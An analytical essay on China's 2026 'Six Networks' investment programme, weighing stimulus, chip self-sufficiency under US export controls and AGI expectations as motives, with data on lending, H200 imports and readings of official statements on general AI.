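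The effort to speed the programme up fits the stimulus explanation much better. After the weak second quarter, the Politburo's July meeting called for stronger counter-cyclical policy, meaning policy to offset a downturn, and repeated its call for progress on the six networks (Xinhua's *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026)). On 28 September the State Council pledged more support for growth. A day later the central bank made cheap loans available for all six networks, in a package that also subsidised mortgages (CNA's *China unveils rate cut, mortgage subsidies to spur growth*).

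In October the finance ministry released 550 billion yuan of unused borrowing quota, including 250 billion for infrastructure. It favoured projects already under way and economically stronger regions that could turn the money into construction fastest, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الصين تعزز التحفيز المالي لإنقاذ النمو الاقتصادي*. Officials with an annual growth target to meet want projects that can spend money before December. A planner concerned only with idle workers might have favoured the north-east, where investment was down 25.9 percent. Bloomberg's *China’s top planner seeks faster construction of state projects* (2026) reported that on 21 November the NDRC again told local authorities to build and pay out faster. Bloomberg Economics estimated that investment in October alone had shrunk 17 percent from a year earlier.

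During the same slump, however, Beijing asked for restraint on computing. At the July press conference, the NDRC's spokesman said that localities must not rush into computing networks all at once and must match supply to demand, according to Securities Times' *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026). Xi repeated the warning on 16 October in Ulanqab, a computing hub in Inner Mongolia. On 25 November, *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, complained that some local state firms had bought chips too weak for current AI models. It warned that failed centres could become a lasting drain on local state capital, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026).

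*Study Times* put the share of server racks in use nationwide at 71.4 percent in June. That is far above the rates of 20 to 30 percent in earlier reports, but the figures may measure different things, since a customer can rent a rack and leave its chips idle most of the day.

Central leaders evidently want these data centres to have customers. If the aim were construction itself, a centre would have served its purpose once it was built, even if it stayed empty. The warnings therefore suggest that stimulus isn't the main motive for building computing capacity. They don't rule it out, because leaders may also have learned from the debts that earlier building booms left behind.

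### Servers and sewage pipes in one programme

Beijing bundles computing with traditional public works at almost every stage. Computing and the traditional networks share a name, a place in the plan and access to the same loans. A stimulus planner would bundle them this way because a broad list offers more projects that can start quickly.

Part of the bundle also has an engineering reason, since data centres need electricity and fast connections. In August the NDRC was setting up a mechanism to coordinate the two big grid companies, the three telecom operators and several computing firms (etnet). The mechanism covers computing, power and communications, but not water, pipes or logistics. The demand for growth better explains why those last three are in the same programme as servers.

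In 2026 investment in computing rose while investment in pipes fell, which shouldn't have happened if stimulus drove both. From January to October, investment in information transmission, which covers telecom and internet infrastructure, rose 32 percent. Investment in supplying electricity, heat, gas and water fell 7.7 percent, and infrastructure investment as a whole fell 5.1 percent. These categories match computing and pipes only roughly, since the first includes phone masts and the second leaves out some drainage work. But it is hard to see how a shared stimulus could produce a gap of about 40 percentage points.

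The gap between spending on servers and spending on pipes may reflect who still had money rather than which one leaders cared about more. Cities pay for much of the pipework, and their income from land sales is less than half of its 2021 peak, according to The Straits Times, while Beijing has also tightened limits on their borrowing. Tencent didn't have these problems. A programme can also be meant as stimulus even if it fails to stimulate the economy. The Straits Times' *China's economy misses forecasts with across-the-board slowdown* (2026) concluded in November that the latest measures hadn't yet reached the economy. In either case, something other than stimulus was driving up spending on computing.

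### Old instruments, new projects

The state's share of the money comes through channels it has used before to support growth. One is Pledged Supplementary Lending (PSL), in which the central bank lends to policy banks (state-owned lenders that finance government priorities) and they lend to projects. In September the central bank cut the one-year PSL rate from 1.75 to 1.5 percent and opened the facility to the six networks, with the stated aim of expanding investment and domestic demand (Xinhua's *China's central bank announces enhanced financial support for economy* (2026)). The rate cut is small, saving a policy bank 25 million yuan a year on a loan of 10 billion.

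The central bank built PSL for construction slumps and now uses it to fund networks. *央行：PSL降息扩围，加大对“六张网”建设的金融支持* (张, 2026) reports that the economist Liu Tao counts three earlier waves of PSL lending. From 2014 to 2019 the loans mainly paid for replacing run-down housing. In late 2022 they went to infrastructure and unfinished homes, and from December 2023 to affordable housing, the renewal of old urban neighbourhoods and public facilities that can double as emergency sites. Liu contrasts this support for property and traditional building with the new focus on networks.

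Policy banks also have newer "policy-based financial instruments", which supply part of a project's own capital so that other banks will lend to it. The 2026 allocation was 800 billion yuan, up from 500 billion in 2025, and the banks had paid it all out by 28 October. Xinhua's *China issues 800 bln yuan via financial instruments to expand investment* (2026) reports that a large share went to AI and the digital economy. How much went to AI alone is less clear. China Development Bank, the largest of the three lenders, put 179 billion of its 365 billion yuan into a group of fields that included AI, but also green development, biomedicine and consumption.

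Special treasury bonds finance an even wider mix, from AI projects to consumer trade-ins. In the first eight months of 2026, the trade-in programme covered 5.35 million cars and over 91 million household appliances, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай емитира специални свръхдългосрочни държавни облигации за 1,3 трилиона юана*. The bonds will be more informative if the draft data-centre plan goes ahead. The plan would need 400 billion yuan a year, half of what the 2026 issue set aside for strategic projects, so the March 2027 budget would have to raise the total, cut spending on other projects or find the money elsewhere.

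The deadlines look like stimulus too. In May the NDRC said it would pay out most of 755 billion yuan of central investment money and 1 trillion yuan of special bonds by the end of June. An official who wants growth this year has more reason to care about that date than someone planning for AI in 2030, at least for spending on farmland and pipes.

### The precedent of 2020

Data centres had been part of a stimulus package before. Covid lockdowns shrank the Chinese economy by almost 7 percent in the first quarter of 2020. In March of that year the Politburo's Standing Committee, its innermost group, called for faster construction of 5G networks, data centres and other "new infrastructure". In April the NDRC defined the term to include AI, cloud computing and intelligent computing centres. In May the government's annual work report listed new infrastructure alongside urbanisation and major transport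 and water projects. The government also sold 1 trillion yuan of special treasury bonds that year to deal with the pandemic's effects.

All of this happened more than two years before ChatGPT, when AGI was hardly a subject in Chinese economic policy. So policymakers can put computing on a list of growth projects, and bundle it with waterworks and bond money, without anyone expecting AGI. The 2020 case is strong evidence that the packaging of the Six Networks doesn't need a special explanation.

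The 2020 precedent fits the 2026 network less well in other respects. The 2020 drive followed a sudden shock within weeks, whereas the 2026 list came out of a five-year planning process. "New infrastructure" was also a loose label for projects that many bodies could pursue separately. In 2026 computing has its own national network and a body to coordinate it with the grid, and Xi has called the network an important decision of the Party's central leadership (Lianhe Zaobao's *习近平考察中国AI算力重镇乌兰察布*). AI's commercial success since ChatGPT could explain the extra attention, but so could a change in what leaders expect from AI, and the comparison with 2020 can't separate the two.

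### A poor way to create jobs

A stimulus planner would normally want projects that employ a lot of people, and a data centre needs few once it is running. Even the building phase involves less construction than the price suggests. In Taizhou, a city in Zhejiang, China Mobile has begun work on a computing centre that will cost 1 billion yuan and hold just over 1,000 servers. The underground pipe programme is expected to cost about 5 trillion yuan for 770,000 kilometres, or roughly 6.5 million per kilometre. For the price of the Taizhou centre, a city could lay or renovate about 150 kilometres of pipe, and much of the money would go to the workers who dig the trenches.

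The slump was also in construction. Spending on construction and installation fell 8.4 percent in 2025, while spending on equipment rose 11.8 percent. Data centres add mainly to equipment spending, which was already growing. By contrast, The Straits Times lists construction work during the property downturn among the hoped-for benefits of the pipe programme.

When Alibaba spends its own money on a data centre it had already planned, the programme adds no demand, even if the NDRC counts the building towards its 4 trillion yuan. By June, Ulanqab had attracted 89 data-centre projects with a total planned cost of over 500 billion yuan, including ones by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. Cheap wind and solar power would have drawn some of them there without a national programme. The state may still add something by supplying land, power lines and permits sooner. The NDRC promises this kind of help,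 but nobody has published an estimate of how much investment it brings forward.

Some of the evidence for a boost to industry predates the Politburo's April meeting. Xinhua's May article cites the optical-module maker Zhongji Xuchuang, whose first-quarter revenue rose 192 percent. That quarter ended four weeks before the meeting, so the programme can't have done much to cause the rise.

If growth were the only aim, pipes, drains and flood defences would do. Computing would have to offer something more to earn its place.

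### How much of each yuan stays in China

Spending on a data centre raises Chinese output only to the extent that it buys things made in China. Economists subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so a server full of foreign chips adds much less than its price.

Suppose a data centre costs 100 yuan, of which 30 pays for the building, power supply and cooling and 70 for chips, servers and other technology. If 50 of the 70 goes on imports, 50 yuan stays in the domestic economy. Under the draft plan's rule of at least 80 percent local technology, imports fall to 14 yuan or less and 86 stays. But Chinese suppliers buy some parts and machines abroad. If imported inputs make up a quarter of the 56 yuan they receive, another 14 leaves the country and 72 remains. These numbers are invented, and the real import share would depend on the project, but such a rule could plausibly make computing a much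 better stimulus. A larger share of spending on pipes would still stay in China, since pipes need few imports apart from iron ore and fuel.

The rule raises domestic spending only if Chinese factories can make more chips. If they are already at full capacity, extra orders mean higher prices and longer waits. Chipmakers seem to be expanding. In the first three quarters of 2026, investment in electronic circuit manufacturing rose 58.7 percent and investment in integrated circuits rose 14.2 percent, while total investment fell 7.2 percent, according to Global Times' *China's innovation-related investment holds steady despite broader fixed-asset decline* (2026). But foreign customers were also buying a lot of Chinese electronics for their own AI boom, so the Six Networks can't explain all of this growth.

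A stimulus planner might not mind if domestic chips cost more, because the buyer's extra cost is a Chinese supplier's income, but a laboratory racing to AGI would mind a lot. A domestic-chip rule therefore fits stimulus better than a race to AGI. It fits self-sufficiency best, though, and that motive would produce the same rule even when the economy was booming.

### Why computing made the list

Stimulus explains the hurry in the second half of 2026 better than any other motive. It also accounts for the packaging and most of the state's financing. Without the slump, the central bank would probably not have made computing eligible for pledged supplementary lending (PSL) in September. But computing had already been on the list for more than six months by then, and the investment figures suggest that companies would have kept building anyway.

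Senior officials give other reasons for including it. In May Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called computing power an important indicator of a nation's overall strength and urged faster improvement of domestic hardware and software (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026)). In October the Party journal *Qiushi* published an article by the network scientist Liu Yunjie (translated in Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*). Liu argues that a shortage of computing power would hold back AI, manufacturing and national defence. Because foreign restrictions keep China short of advanced chips, he wants to link scattered computing centres so they can work as one. Neither Ding's argument nor Liu's depends on how many people the network employs or on AGI.

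The official target also suggests that the government wants the computing capacity itself, not just the demand that building it creates. The industry ministry's plan sets a goal of 9,800 EFLOPS (quintillion calculations per second) of AI computing by 2030, according to City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*. A planner who wanted only demand would set a target for money spent or work completed, whereas the ministry would presumably prefer to get this capacity for less money.

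A recovery would make the stimulus motive easier to measure. If growth picks up and Beijing cuts spending on both pipes and computing, stimulus was a stronger motive than it now appears. If Beijing cuts spending on pipes but keeps paying for computing, the slump mostly gave central leaders an opportunity to build something they already wanted.

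## Checking for self-sufficiency under export controls

Chinese leaders say openly that they want AI hardware of their own, so this motive doesn't have to be inferred from spending. RAND reported that at a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi stressed "self-reliance" and called for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software. This motive conflicts with AGI expectations when China chooses chips. American chips are better than Chinese ones, so China has to weigh more computing power now against suppliers that Washington can't cut off later.

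### Washington's controls and Beijing's responses

The dates below come mainly from Wang, RAND and Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market for AI chips. Its H20 chip is weaker than its H200.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | First round of the national chip fund, 138.7 billion yuan |
| 2018 | First controls on chipmaking equipment | |
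| 2019 | | Second round, 204 billion yuan |
| October 2022 | Sweeping controls on advanced chips | |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to chips designed to fall just under the limits | |
| 2024 | | Third round, 344 billion yuan |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licence requirement, which Washington never enforced | AI fund of 60 billion yuan |
| Later in 2025 | Ban on the H20 | Pressure on companies to switch to Chinese chips |
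| December 2025 to January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case | |
| June 2026 | | Reported draft target of 80 percent local technology in state data centres |
| July and August 2026 | | Limited H200 imports for training |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting computing power abroad | Large-scale H200 imports still on hold |

### AlphaGo, sanctions or the calendar

Wang links the second round of the chip fund to "China's AlphaGo moment" and the third to ChatGPT. AlphaGo was the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. If she is right, the fund is good evidence that AI breakthroughs can influence central government spending.

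But sanctions explain the dates at least as well. The first equipment controls came a year before the second round, closer to it than AlphaGo's victories were. The third round came about a year and a half after ChatGPT, but it also followed the controls of October 2022 and October 2023.

The three funding rounds came five years apart, in 2014, 2019 and 2024, which is what we would expect if officials simply raised new money whenever the old money had gone out. This explains the dates without AlphaGo or the equipment controls, including the date of the first round, which came before both.

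The second round was 47 percent larger than the first, but the Chinese economy also grew by about half in nominal terms over those five years, so economic growth alone may account for the increase. The third round was 69 percent larger than the second, well ahead of economic growth. Something probably changed between 2019 and 2024, but the release of ChatGPT and the two waves of chip controls all fall in that period, so the increase alone doesn't show what caused it.

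The fund's investments are more informative than the timing of its fundraising. Wang lists the chipmaker SMIC, the memory producer YMTC and the toolmakers NAURA and Piotech among the companies that the first round supported, and says that the third was meant to expand production of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. A new Chinese chipmaking machine takes years to improve the supply of AI chips, so funding one would do little for an official who expected AGI in 2027 but would be worthwhile to one who wanted independence by 2035.

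The industry and finance ministries set up the AI fund in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its export controls, so Wang presents it as a response to them. But preparation must have started earlier, as with the Bank of China's programme that month, so the ministries had either seen the controls coming or had other reasons. The fund's breadth also fits industrial policy better than self-sufficiency. It backs young companies across the whole AI industry, from computing and data to robots and self-driving cars, which seems an odd way to replace Nvidia.

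### Chinese chips by order

The rules for state data centres are a more direct response to the controls. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) describes how they became stricter. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly offered electricity subsidies of up to 50 percent to large centres that used domestic chips. Later guidelines required any data centre with government support to use only domestic chips and to replace foreign ones in projects already under way.

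The 80 percent target in the draft plan for state-run data centres looks less strict than a rule allowing "only domestic chips", but the two may not be comparable, since the target covers technology in general. Bloomberg's sources named Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, among the suppliers. In May 2026 nine types of Chinese AI chip passed a government security review, which made wider use in sensitive sectors possible.

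Replacing foreign chips in unfinished projects is the hardest of these measures to reconcile with a belief that AGI is near. An official who fears that the US will cut off supplies has good reason to fund Chinese chips, but no obvious reason to remove American ones that have already arrived. The evidence is limited because Tao's account is a short note from a consultancy, and because the chips may have gone to private companies, in which case China lost some time but not much computing power.

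### The H200s in Hong Kong

Washington's decision to allow H200 sales is a better test of China's motives than its export controls are, because it offered China more chips, and better ones than Chinese companies could make. A government in a hurry to reach AGI should have taken as many as it could get.

The H200 is about a generation behind Nvidia's best chip, but Chinese chips still can't match some of the H200's capabilities, especially for training models. The figures below come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), as relayed by Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, and from a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The first two rows include a similar chip from AMD, Nvidia's American rival.

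| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked Washington for permission to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Washington approved | 879,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Beijing's reported limit on purchases for training | Under 200,000 |
| Several large internet companies received | About 10,000 each |

Both governments held back shipments. Washington approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked for, though it may still have been considering other applications. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, it also capped exports to China at half of what the seller shipped to American customers, required an outside laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and imposed a 25 percent tariff on chips that entered the country on their way to China. These conditions may explain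 much of the early delay. In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

American conditions can't easily explain why the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, because the chips had presumably met those conditions. CNA's sources said Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports even though Chinese technology companies wanted the chips. Washington had cleared ten Chinese buyers. Even if each had received 10,000 chips, the total would be only a sixth of the number waiting in Hong Kong.

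The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and doesn't fit well with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. If that had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000. A year earlier, a server with eight H200s cost roughly $300,000 in mainland China, or over $37,000 per chip including the rest of the server. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales in other quarters or to customers in other countries, or the count may be too high. Even if there were far fewer than 600,000 chips, Beijing was still turning away chips that its own companies wanted, which is what matters for the argument.

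In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200 chips for training models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. Analysts said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). So Beijing was less opposed to Chinese companies using American chips than to having large numbers of them inside China.

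### Companies still want American chips

Private companies behaved differently from the government. They applied for millions of H200s, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington bans from China, were on sale for more than 20 million yuan. Some Chinese developers seem to have used Blackwell chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, suggesting they were trained on this hardware.

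Companies can also rent foreign chips abroad. Hutong Research estimates in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* that overseas data centres supply about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Before November 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this overseas capacity to grow within a year from the equivalent of 1 million H100s (an earlier Nvidia chip) to 2.8 million.

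Washington then moved to close this route. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, anyone who knowingly supplies advanced American chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if the centre gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The limit equals roughly 750 H200s. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule would set everyone in China back. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. In the same week, Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

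These purchases show that companies want the best chips soon, but not why. Both a founder who expects AGI and a cloud company with customers waiting would pay three times the old price for a server. The purchases are also poor evidence about the government, which was trying to steer the same companies towards Chinese suppliers.

Those suppliers were gaining market share. Nvidia had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Hutong Research. In the first half of 2026 it had 34 percent and Huawei had 28, according to Yeniçağ's *Çin pazarında yapay zekâ depremi*, a Turkish article that doesn't name the industry report it relies on. Huawei's head, Eric Xu, has since claimed that his company now outsells Nvidia in China. In ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, he concedes that Chinese chips are less powerful but says that their supply is assured. Xu has a commercial interest in making this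 argument, but it fairly states the case for independence.

### The best chips now, or more chips later

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when the two motives lead to different choices. Suppose a planner must choose between imported and domestic chips. Imports add 100 units of computing power every year. Domestic chips add 40 units in the first year, and that amount grows by 40 percent a year as factories expand, to 56 in the second year and 78 in the third.

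Now suppose that each year after the first, there is a 20 percent risk that Washington cuts off imports for good. Expected imports are then 80 units in the second year and 64 in the third. The table shows the total computing power installed by the end of each year. The last column shows the yearly risk at which the two choices would be equal.

| Year | Domestic chips | Imports, no risk | Imports, 20% yearly risk | Risk at which they are equal |
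|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 100 | None high enough |
| 2 | 96 | 200 | 180 | None high enough |
| 3 | 174 | 300 | 244 | About 50% |
| 4 | 284 | 400 | 295 | About 23% |
| 5 | 438 | 500 | 336 | About 7% |
| 6 | 653 | 600 | 369 | Domestic already ahead |

If supplies were certain, domestic chips would become a better choice than imports for the planner in the sixth year. With a 20 percent supply risk, that would happen in the fifth year.

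A planner who expects AGI in two years should import chips, however much she fears a cutoff. Even if she knew that imports would stop after the first year, she would have 100 units by the end of the second, against 96 from domestic chips. But if she expects AGI in five years, a 7 percent yearly risk of a cutoff is enough to make domestic chips the better choice. Analysts would usually call both timelines short, but choosing domestic chips is good evidence only against the two-year one.

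The result depends on several assumptions. The planner counts a domestic unit as equal to an imported one, although RAND reported in mid-2025 that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware. She assumes that imports stay at 100 a year, but foreign chips keep improving. If imports grew by 20 percent a year with no risk of a cutoff, domestic chips wouldn't catch up until the tenth year. She also assumes that domestic supply can keep growing by 40 percent, but in late 2026 SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the newest chips. However, if the first year's imports are also at risk, domestic chips take the lead a year earlier, with 284 units against 236.

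The most important assumption is that the planner must choose between buying foreign chips and developing Chinese ones. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, describes the Chinese approach as a "mix-and-match strategy" that uses foreign chips for the most advanced tasks while Huawei and others catch up. The two goals may conflict, since a company that buys an H200 may not buy a Huawei chip, and Huawei needs customers to improve. But Xu admits that Huawei can't meet demand even within China. While its factories are sold out, most H200s would add to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei.

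Suppose the planner allows both imports and domestic chips, and competition from imports slows domestic growth from 40 to 30 percent a year. With the same 20 percent risk of a cutoff, she has 698 units after five years, against 438 from domestic chips alone. Refusing imports doesn't leave her with more until the eighth year, when she has 1,376 units against 1,370. Refusing them therefore makes sense for a planner who is looking most of a decade ahead or who values independence for its own sake.

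### A believer who fears a cutoff

Officials who expected AGI soon but feared a cutoff would also want Chinese chips, and events in November 2026 make that fear look reasonable. Fear of a cutoff can explain the chip fund and the 80 percent target, which are about as likely whether or not leaders expect AGI.

Fear of a cutoff doesn't explain the chips in Hong Kong. Greater fear should make officials more eager to bring chips in early, since Washington can't stop a shipment that has already arrived. RAND reports that Chinese AI companies have stockpiled chips for this reason. Officials who expected AGI within a few years and feared a cutoff should have let in every H200 they could get and funded Huawei as well.

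Chinese officials might still have had other reasons to refuse H200 imports. Nvidia has built software that can show which country a chip is operating in, and a bill before Congress would make such checks compulsory, so officials may have worried about surveillance. They may have been withholding approval to gain leverage in trade talks. Until November they could also assume that Chinese companies would go on training models in Malaysia or Singapore, so keeping H200s out of the mainland would set those companies back less. And the ministry officials who handle import approvals may not know or share the Politburo's beliefs about AGI.

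China gives up more by keeping the H200s out now that the overseas route is closing. A scholar who advises the government on AI told The Straits Times that he would rather see the new curbs as a "window period" in which China could grow. Someone who thought the next two years would decide the future of AI would find it hard to be so relaxed, although people also say such things to appear untroubled by bad news.

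I would weigh the H200 decision most heavily as evidence against the belief that computing power over the next two or three years will decide who reaches AGI.

Leaders who held that belief would hardly have left chips in a warehouse when their own companies were desperate to buy them. But the decision is little evidence against leaders expecting AGI in the mid-2030s, or expecting it to come from robots or new methods that need fewer advanced chips. A planner who expected AGI in 2035 and one who had never thought about AGI could both fund Huawei, ration the H200 and wait.

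## Weighing what officials and company heads say about AGI

Chinese leaders, officials and founders often talk about AI, and some use the Chinese term for AGI. It is hard to tell from these statements what they expect, because an official may repeat the term without having any view about AGI, or may expect AGI and have good reasons to keep quiet.

### Who is speaking, and who has to listen

An official statement matters more when more people have to act on it. The Politburo often publishes a short summary, called a readout, after a meeting, and every ministry and province studies it for instructions. An article in a Party journal doesn't oblige anyone to act, though officials read it for hints. The table ranks speakers roughly by this authority. Its last two columns are guesses based on each speaker's incentives.

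| Speaker | Who has to act | Why they might say "AGI" without expecting it | Why they might expect it and not say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo, in readouts | All officials | An event such as ChatGPT has made the term current | Foreign governments read the text too |
| State Council and NDRC, in plans | Ministries, provinces, state firms | Every ministry wants its field mentioned | Plans need targets that officials can count |
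| Ministries, in funding calls | Applicants | They copy the Politburo's wording | Their job is industry or growth |
| Party journals and newspapers | Nobody directly | They have to explain a slogan | Editors wait for leaders to speak first |
| Cities, in local plans | City departments | It shows loyalty and attracts companies | Factories and jobs impress superiors more |
| Scientists | Nobody | It helps them win grants | Colleagues may think it unserious |
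| Company heads | Their employees | It attracts investors and researchers | It may alarm regulators in Beijing or Washington |

Authoritative statements are not necessarily candid. A readout is good evidence of what the state will try to do, but a committee writes it, so it may not match what any one member thinks. A founder talking about his own company has no authority over the state, but he may well mean what he says.

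Scientists have little formal authority, but officials listen to some of them. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cites Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, on the "world of ideas" that inspires and shapes policy. One such scientist, Gao Wen, runs a large state laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI. In February 2025 he wrote in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. This suggests leaders have heard the case for AGI, though not that they accept it.

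Officials also choose words for foreign audiences. In September 2026 President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", and the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it attached importance to his choice of term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The reply was politeness before further talks and shouldn't be counted as a Chinese forecast of superintelligence. Reassuring statements need the same caution. In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China wouldn't "blindly follow trends" or join unrestrained international competition. ChinaTalk's Skeptic takes this as evidence that China isn't racing, while the Believer calls it diplomatic talk. The Believer may be right, but then he should discount Gao's words too, because Gao heads a state laboratory and has an interest in telling the state that AI decides who leads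 the world.

### What 通用人工智能 means

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that translates, writes code and answers questions, rather than a system that only recognises faces. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "for general use", as in a charger that fits every phone.

The context often shows which meaning a writer intends. In a July commentary on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, Zhong (2026) reported Elon Musk's warning that AI might escape human control once 通用人工智能 exists. General-purpose chatbots already existed, so the term has to mean AGI here. In January, a *People's Daily* commentator wrote that people discuss 通用人工智能 with enthusiasm and used a separate term for superintelligence, which also points to AGI (*为何全球关注超级人工智能*, 2026).

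The industry ministry used 通用 differently in June 2025. After a meeting on AI in manufacturing, it told its units to coordinate "general large models" (通用大模型) with models for particular industries. The contrast shows that "general" meant "not specialised". The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless concludes that this meeting made AGI part of national industrial strategy.

The 2017 national AI plan is harder to interpret. It lists a research topic that Jamestown translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The topic is the mathematics of general AI if 通用 ("general") modifies "artificial intelligence", but general-purpose mathematics for AI of any kind if it modifies "models". Jamestown takes the first reading and treats AGI as a policy aim from 2017 on, but later in the article it says policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI.

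These examples show that Party outlets sometimes used the term to mean AGI in 2026. They are too few to show how usage has changed, and they don't establish what the Politburo meant by the term three years earlier.

### The Politburo in April 2023

The Politburo's April 2023 readout is the most authoritative text that uses the term 通用人工智能. About five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called for developing 通用人工智能 and for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders had never used the term before.

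The Believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI at the time, so leaders who put the term in such an important text must have discussed human-level AI. The Skeptic replies that they may mostly have been thinking of large language models. His better argument is that Party media usually explain important Politburo announcements afterwards. A couple of months after the readout, a *People's Daily* article referred to the meeting and distinguished specialised AI from general-purpose AI, which it described as systems that can do many tasks and are still at an early stage.

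I find the Skeptic more convincing, at least about what lower-level officials would have understood. The explanation went out to the people who had to carry out the instruction, and the industry ministry's response, which put AGI in a funding round alongside the metaverse, fits that reading. But a newspaper article can't prove what Politburo members said to each other. The Skeptic also never really answers the quotation from Gao, which appeared in the same newspaper almost two years later and described something much closer to AGI.

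Local plans followed quickly. In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures to promote 通用人工智能, including "exploring new paths" towards it through robots and brain-inspired systems. The eastern province of Anhui adopted a three-year action plan for general AI and ran a competition that drew more than 300 teams, with subsidies for some winners that moved their projects there. Inner Mongolia held a similar contest in Ulanqab. The Believer counts these plans as a shift towards AGI. The Skeptic points out that their details mostly concern health care, government services, urban management and self-driving cars. Local officials had obvious reasons to adopt the Politburo's new term, however they understood it.

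The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a local project, opened in 2020 with support from the city, the science ministry and the education ministry. It is older than both the readout and ChatGPT, so it can't be a response to either. Its task was to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which clearly means AGI or something close to it. This is Jamestown's best evidence that parts of the state wanted AGI for its own sake. However, governments support plenty of long-range research that they don't expect to produce results soon, so the institute is weak evidence of when officials expected AGI.

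### The AI Plus plan and the Five-Year Plan

The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 set out to spread AI through the economy, science and government. Jamestown argues that the plan made AGI part of national planning. It quotes passages about AI agents, "AI-native enterprises", foundation models for science and a "revolutionary leap in productive forces", with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. None of the Chinese phrases it quotes from the plan contains the term for AGI, 通用人工智能. Jamestown calls these capabilities "AGI-adjacent", so its conclusion depends on assuming that a government that wants AI agents everywhere also wants AGI.

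The State Council's plan is more ambitious than the Skeptic suggested when he joked, months before its publication, that the slogan "AI+" means AI plus anything but AGI. Science and technology come first among the plan's six priority areas, according to the Hong Kong news report *內地將｢科學智能｣寫入新質生產力文件* (HK01, 2026). An official who expected AI to make discoveries by itself might well put science first, but so might one who had no view about AGI. The same report quotes Li Guojie, a senior computer scientist, who argued in August 2026 that AI for science will probably become irreversible before AGI arrives. He thinks researchers will come to depend on it as long as it keeps giving results that engineers can reproduce and use, even if it has no self-awareness.

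The fifteenth Five-Year Plan repeats some of the same language. Yang (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, quotes its passage on digital technology, which calls for using China's abundant data, complete industrial system and many applications, and for extending "AI+". The passage ends with another reference to a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces and doesn't mention AGI. The Plan may mention AGI elsewhere, but a mention in a list of research topics would raise the same translation question and wouldn't show that planners expect AGI by 2030.

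The phrase "revolutionary leap" is poor evidence that a writer believes in AGI, because Marxist writers have talked about revolutions in the productive forces since long before computers. Yang, writing in a sister journal of *Qiushi*, quotes the phrase with approval but describes AI as a new "production tool" that extends human abilities. He warns that treating AI as a kind of living being could lead to strategic mistakes.

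### *Qiushi* and the "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

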